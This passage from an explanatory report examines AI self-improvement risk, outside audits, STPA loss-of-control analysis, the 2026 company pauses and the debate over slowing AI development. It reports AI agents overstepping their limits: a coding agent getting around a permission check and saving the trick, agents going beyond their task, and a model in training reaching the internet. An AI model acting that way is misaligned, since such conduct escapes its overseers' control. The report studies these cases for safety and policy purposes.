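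Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz considers the four organisations good choices but says the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise of employee-level access. The amount of access matters less if assessors have no power to stop anything and the company ignores what they find.

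Assessors also face far more material than people can read. METR's investigation of the July incident covered about 1,300 agent transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the records, and by the end was allowed to process up to 400 million word fragments a minute. It would take more than a million people reading at ordinary speed to match that rate. An outside assessor may therefore share the company's weakness of having to trust one AI's account of what another did.

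### Looking for hazards before they appear

Engineers can also look for dangerous decisions without waiting for a warning. One way is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method used earlier to find unsafe commands for train doors.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied STPA to systems that include AI. They treated loss of control as a failure in a loop, in which a controller gives commands, a process responds and sensors report the result. For each part of the loop, they listed ways AI could make it fail. For example, the controller may follow a poor rule or have an inaccurate model of the process, or information or commands may arrive too late. They found that an AI can do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still contribute to a loss of control.

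Their main product is a set of prompts for analysts, which they demonstrated on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They analysed only a simple control loop in normal operation. They acknowledge that they haven't yet fully addressed AI that improves itself, groups of AI agents, or systems in which nobody has overall control. Self-improving research could involve all three.

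The same kind of analysis could still be useful to an AI company. Analysts would assume that a self-improvement loop had already started and ask which ordinary decisions had become unsafe:

| Decision | Danger if the loop has already started | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Let the newest model write its successor's tests | The tests may miss the faults that the two models share | People and an older model write the tests |
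| Give research agents permanent access to training systems | A later, more capable agent may misuse the access | Access expires unless a person renews it |
| Delete old models and training records | The company can't return to a version from before the loop started | Keep copies that the agents can't alter |

Gong and colleagues deal directly with repeated self-modification, using the example of a coding agent that gets around a permission check to finish a task. If the agent keeps no record of the trick, the problem ends there. But if it saves the trick as a useful skill and receives a high score, it will use the trick again, and a model trained on its work may learn the same habit. Deleting the original record wouldn't remove the habit from that model.

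From a review of existing research, they identify six ways in which safety can deteriorate over successive changes:

- An AI's priorities drift away from what people intended.
- Later changes build on earlier errors.
- False or malicious information enters the AI's stored experience.
- A safety protection weakens while performance improves.
- The process for choosing changes becomes biased or shifts over time.
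- Unsafe tendencies pass to successors or to other systems.

This review provides better evidence that each problem can occur than that the problems will build up. Gong and colleagues say the experiments they cite don't necessarily show that the problems accumulate under recursive self-improvement. They recommend checking individual versions, the changes between them, long sequences of changes and whole families of descendants.

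Checking one change isn't enough, because a small risk of losing a protection adds up over successive models. Suppose each new model has a 99% chance of keeping an important protection. The chance that the protection has been lost is then 6% after six rounds and 23% after 26. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 rounds without a loss to show that the risk per round was below 1%. It could never get that evidence in time, so it would have to test the protection again in every new model.

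If people discovered the onset late, good records would help them identify which models had inherited a fault and return to a version from before the fault appeared. This is a form of resilience, but it works only while the company controls all copies of the models.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early case, in which employees using a new model found failures that the company's tests had missed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports pauses in August.

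| Date | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | OpenAI | Internal access to a model designed for long tasks | New kinds of failure |
| July | OpenAI | Some research runs in which frontier models could execute code | The Hugging Face incident |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of one type of training, and its largest planned run | Tighter security after the incident, and a new model's hacking abilities |
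| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for frontier models | A model in training reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for security and safety work |

OpenAI paused work in response to problems that people had already recognised, so such pauses wouldn't help with an onset that nobody had noticed. They do show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice. OpenAI says the cost and delay to its research were great.

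Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Reuters reports that during the delay Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is evidence of useful work, though the number means little unless we know how serious the issues were.

### The case for slowing down before there is proof

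Amodei argued generally for slowing down in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he changed his position because AI had begun to help build its successors and the July incident showed how agents could go beyond their task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked companies to let in outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreement with China. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* quotes his hope of gaining "even an extra year or two" for safety research.

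*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

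OpenAI takes a narrower position on self-improvement. In a post quoted by Business Today, the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. It also wants the decision to depend on informed democratic choices. This position would rule out full autonomy but not a rapid acceleration with people still involved, and OpenAI doesn't say in its statement how fast would be too fast.

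How much companies need to slow down depends on whether they have missed an acceleration. Suppose essential safety research needs 12 months, and companies estimate that AI will become dangerous in eight months at the current pace. By that estimate, they must slow to two thirds of the current pace. If progress is really twice as fast as they think, they have only four months and must slow to one third. Slowing only to two thirds would then give them six months, enough time for half the safety research.

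### Objections to slowing down

Part of the objection is about lost benefits. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, distinguishes strong recursion, in which AI controls the development of its successors, from weak recursion, in which a technology helps produce the next version of itself. The essay supports laws against handing control to AI, but warns that fear of all self-improvement could block progress in medicine and harm economic growth and national security.

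Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, and a six-week delay postponed that benefit by six weeks. About 115,000 more people would die because of the delay. It would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by more than about one in 70,000. This low threshold doesn't settle whether to delay, because a delay that gave the lead to a more careless developer could raise the chance of catastrophe by as much.

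Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei replies that democratic countries are far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that they can restrict China's access to chips. But a country that slows down alone can delay its progress only by as much as its lead before a rival overtakes it. With a six-month lead, it could work at half speed for a year, which would delay its progress by six months. To gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants, the United States would need a lead of a year or two, or rivals who also slowed down.

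Jensen Huang, chief executive of chipmaker Nvidia, objected to Amodei's general approach in June 2025, before either essay. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that people who want to develop a technology safely should do it in the open instead of asking the public to trust work done in private. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and would lose from a slowdown. But Huang's point about secrecy has some merit, given how much evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report, though publishing some of that material might have helped rivals speed up.

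Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the five principles but doubts that testing and audits will have much effect unless someone can enforce them.

### What outsiders can verify

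Any agreement to slow down would be hard to verify. According to Scientific American, when Anthropic called in June for a way to coordinate a slowdown or pause, it cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said all the leading AI companies would have to take part. Inspectors could count missiles and watch them being destroyed. They could also monitor a large data centre, but measuring how much an AI contributed to a new idea would be much harder.

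The public currently has to take the companies' word for most of the measures introduced in 2026:

| Measure or result | Who has confirmed it publicly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's replay of the July incident | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI's alert within 15 minutes in September | OpenAI only |
| OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring | OpenAI only |
| The length and scope of OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI only |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic only |
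| Anthropic's six-week delay and 18,000 security fixes | Anthropic only |
| Flaws in OpenAI's monitoring before 21 July | METR and Redwood, in a summary that OpenAI could redact |

Embedded evaluators could check several of these. For instance, they could compare the date Anthropic finished a model with the date the model first worked on its successor.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much progress comes from AI's ideas. Requiring them to report these figures would be an easy first step. It would also fit Fist and Khan's recommendation in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* to prepare for a slowdown with policies that would do little harm if the danger proved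 exaggerated. Without such figures, a government that decided to slow self-improvement would have trouble telling which work to slow, or whether it had succeeded.
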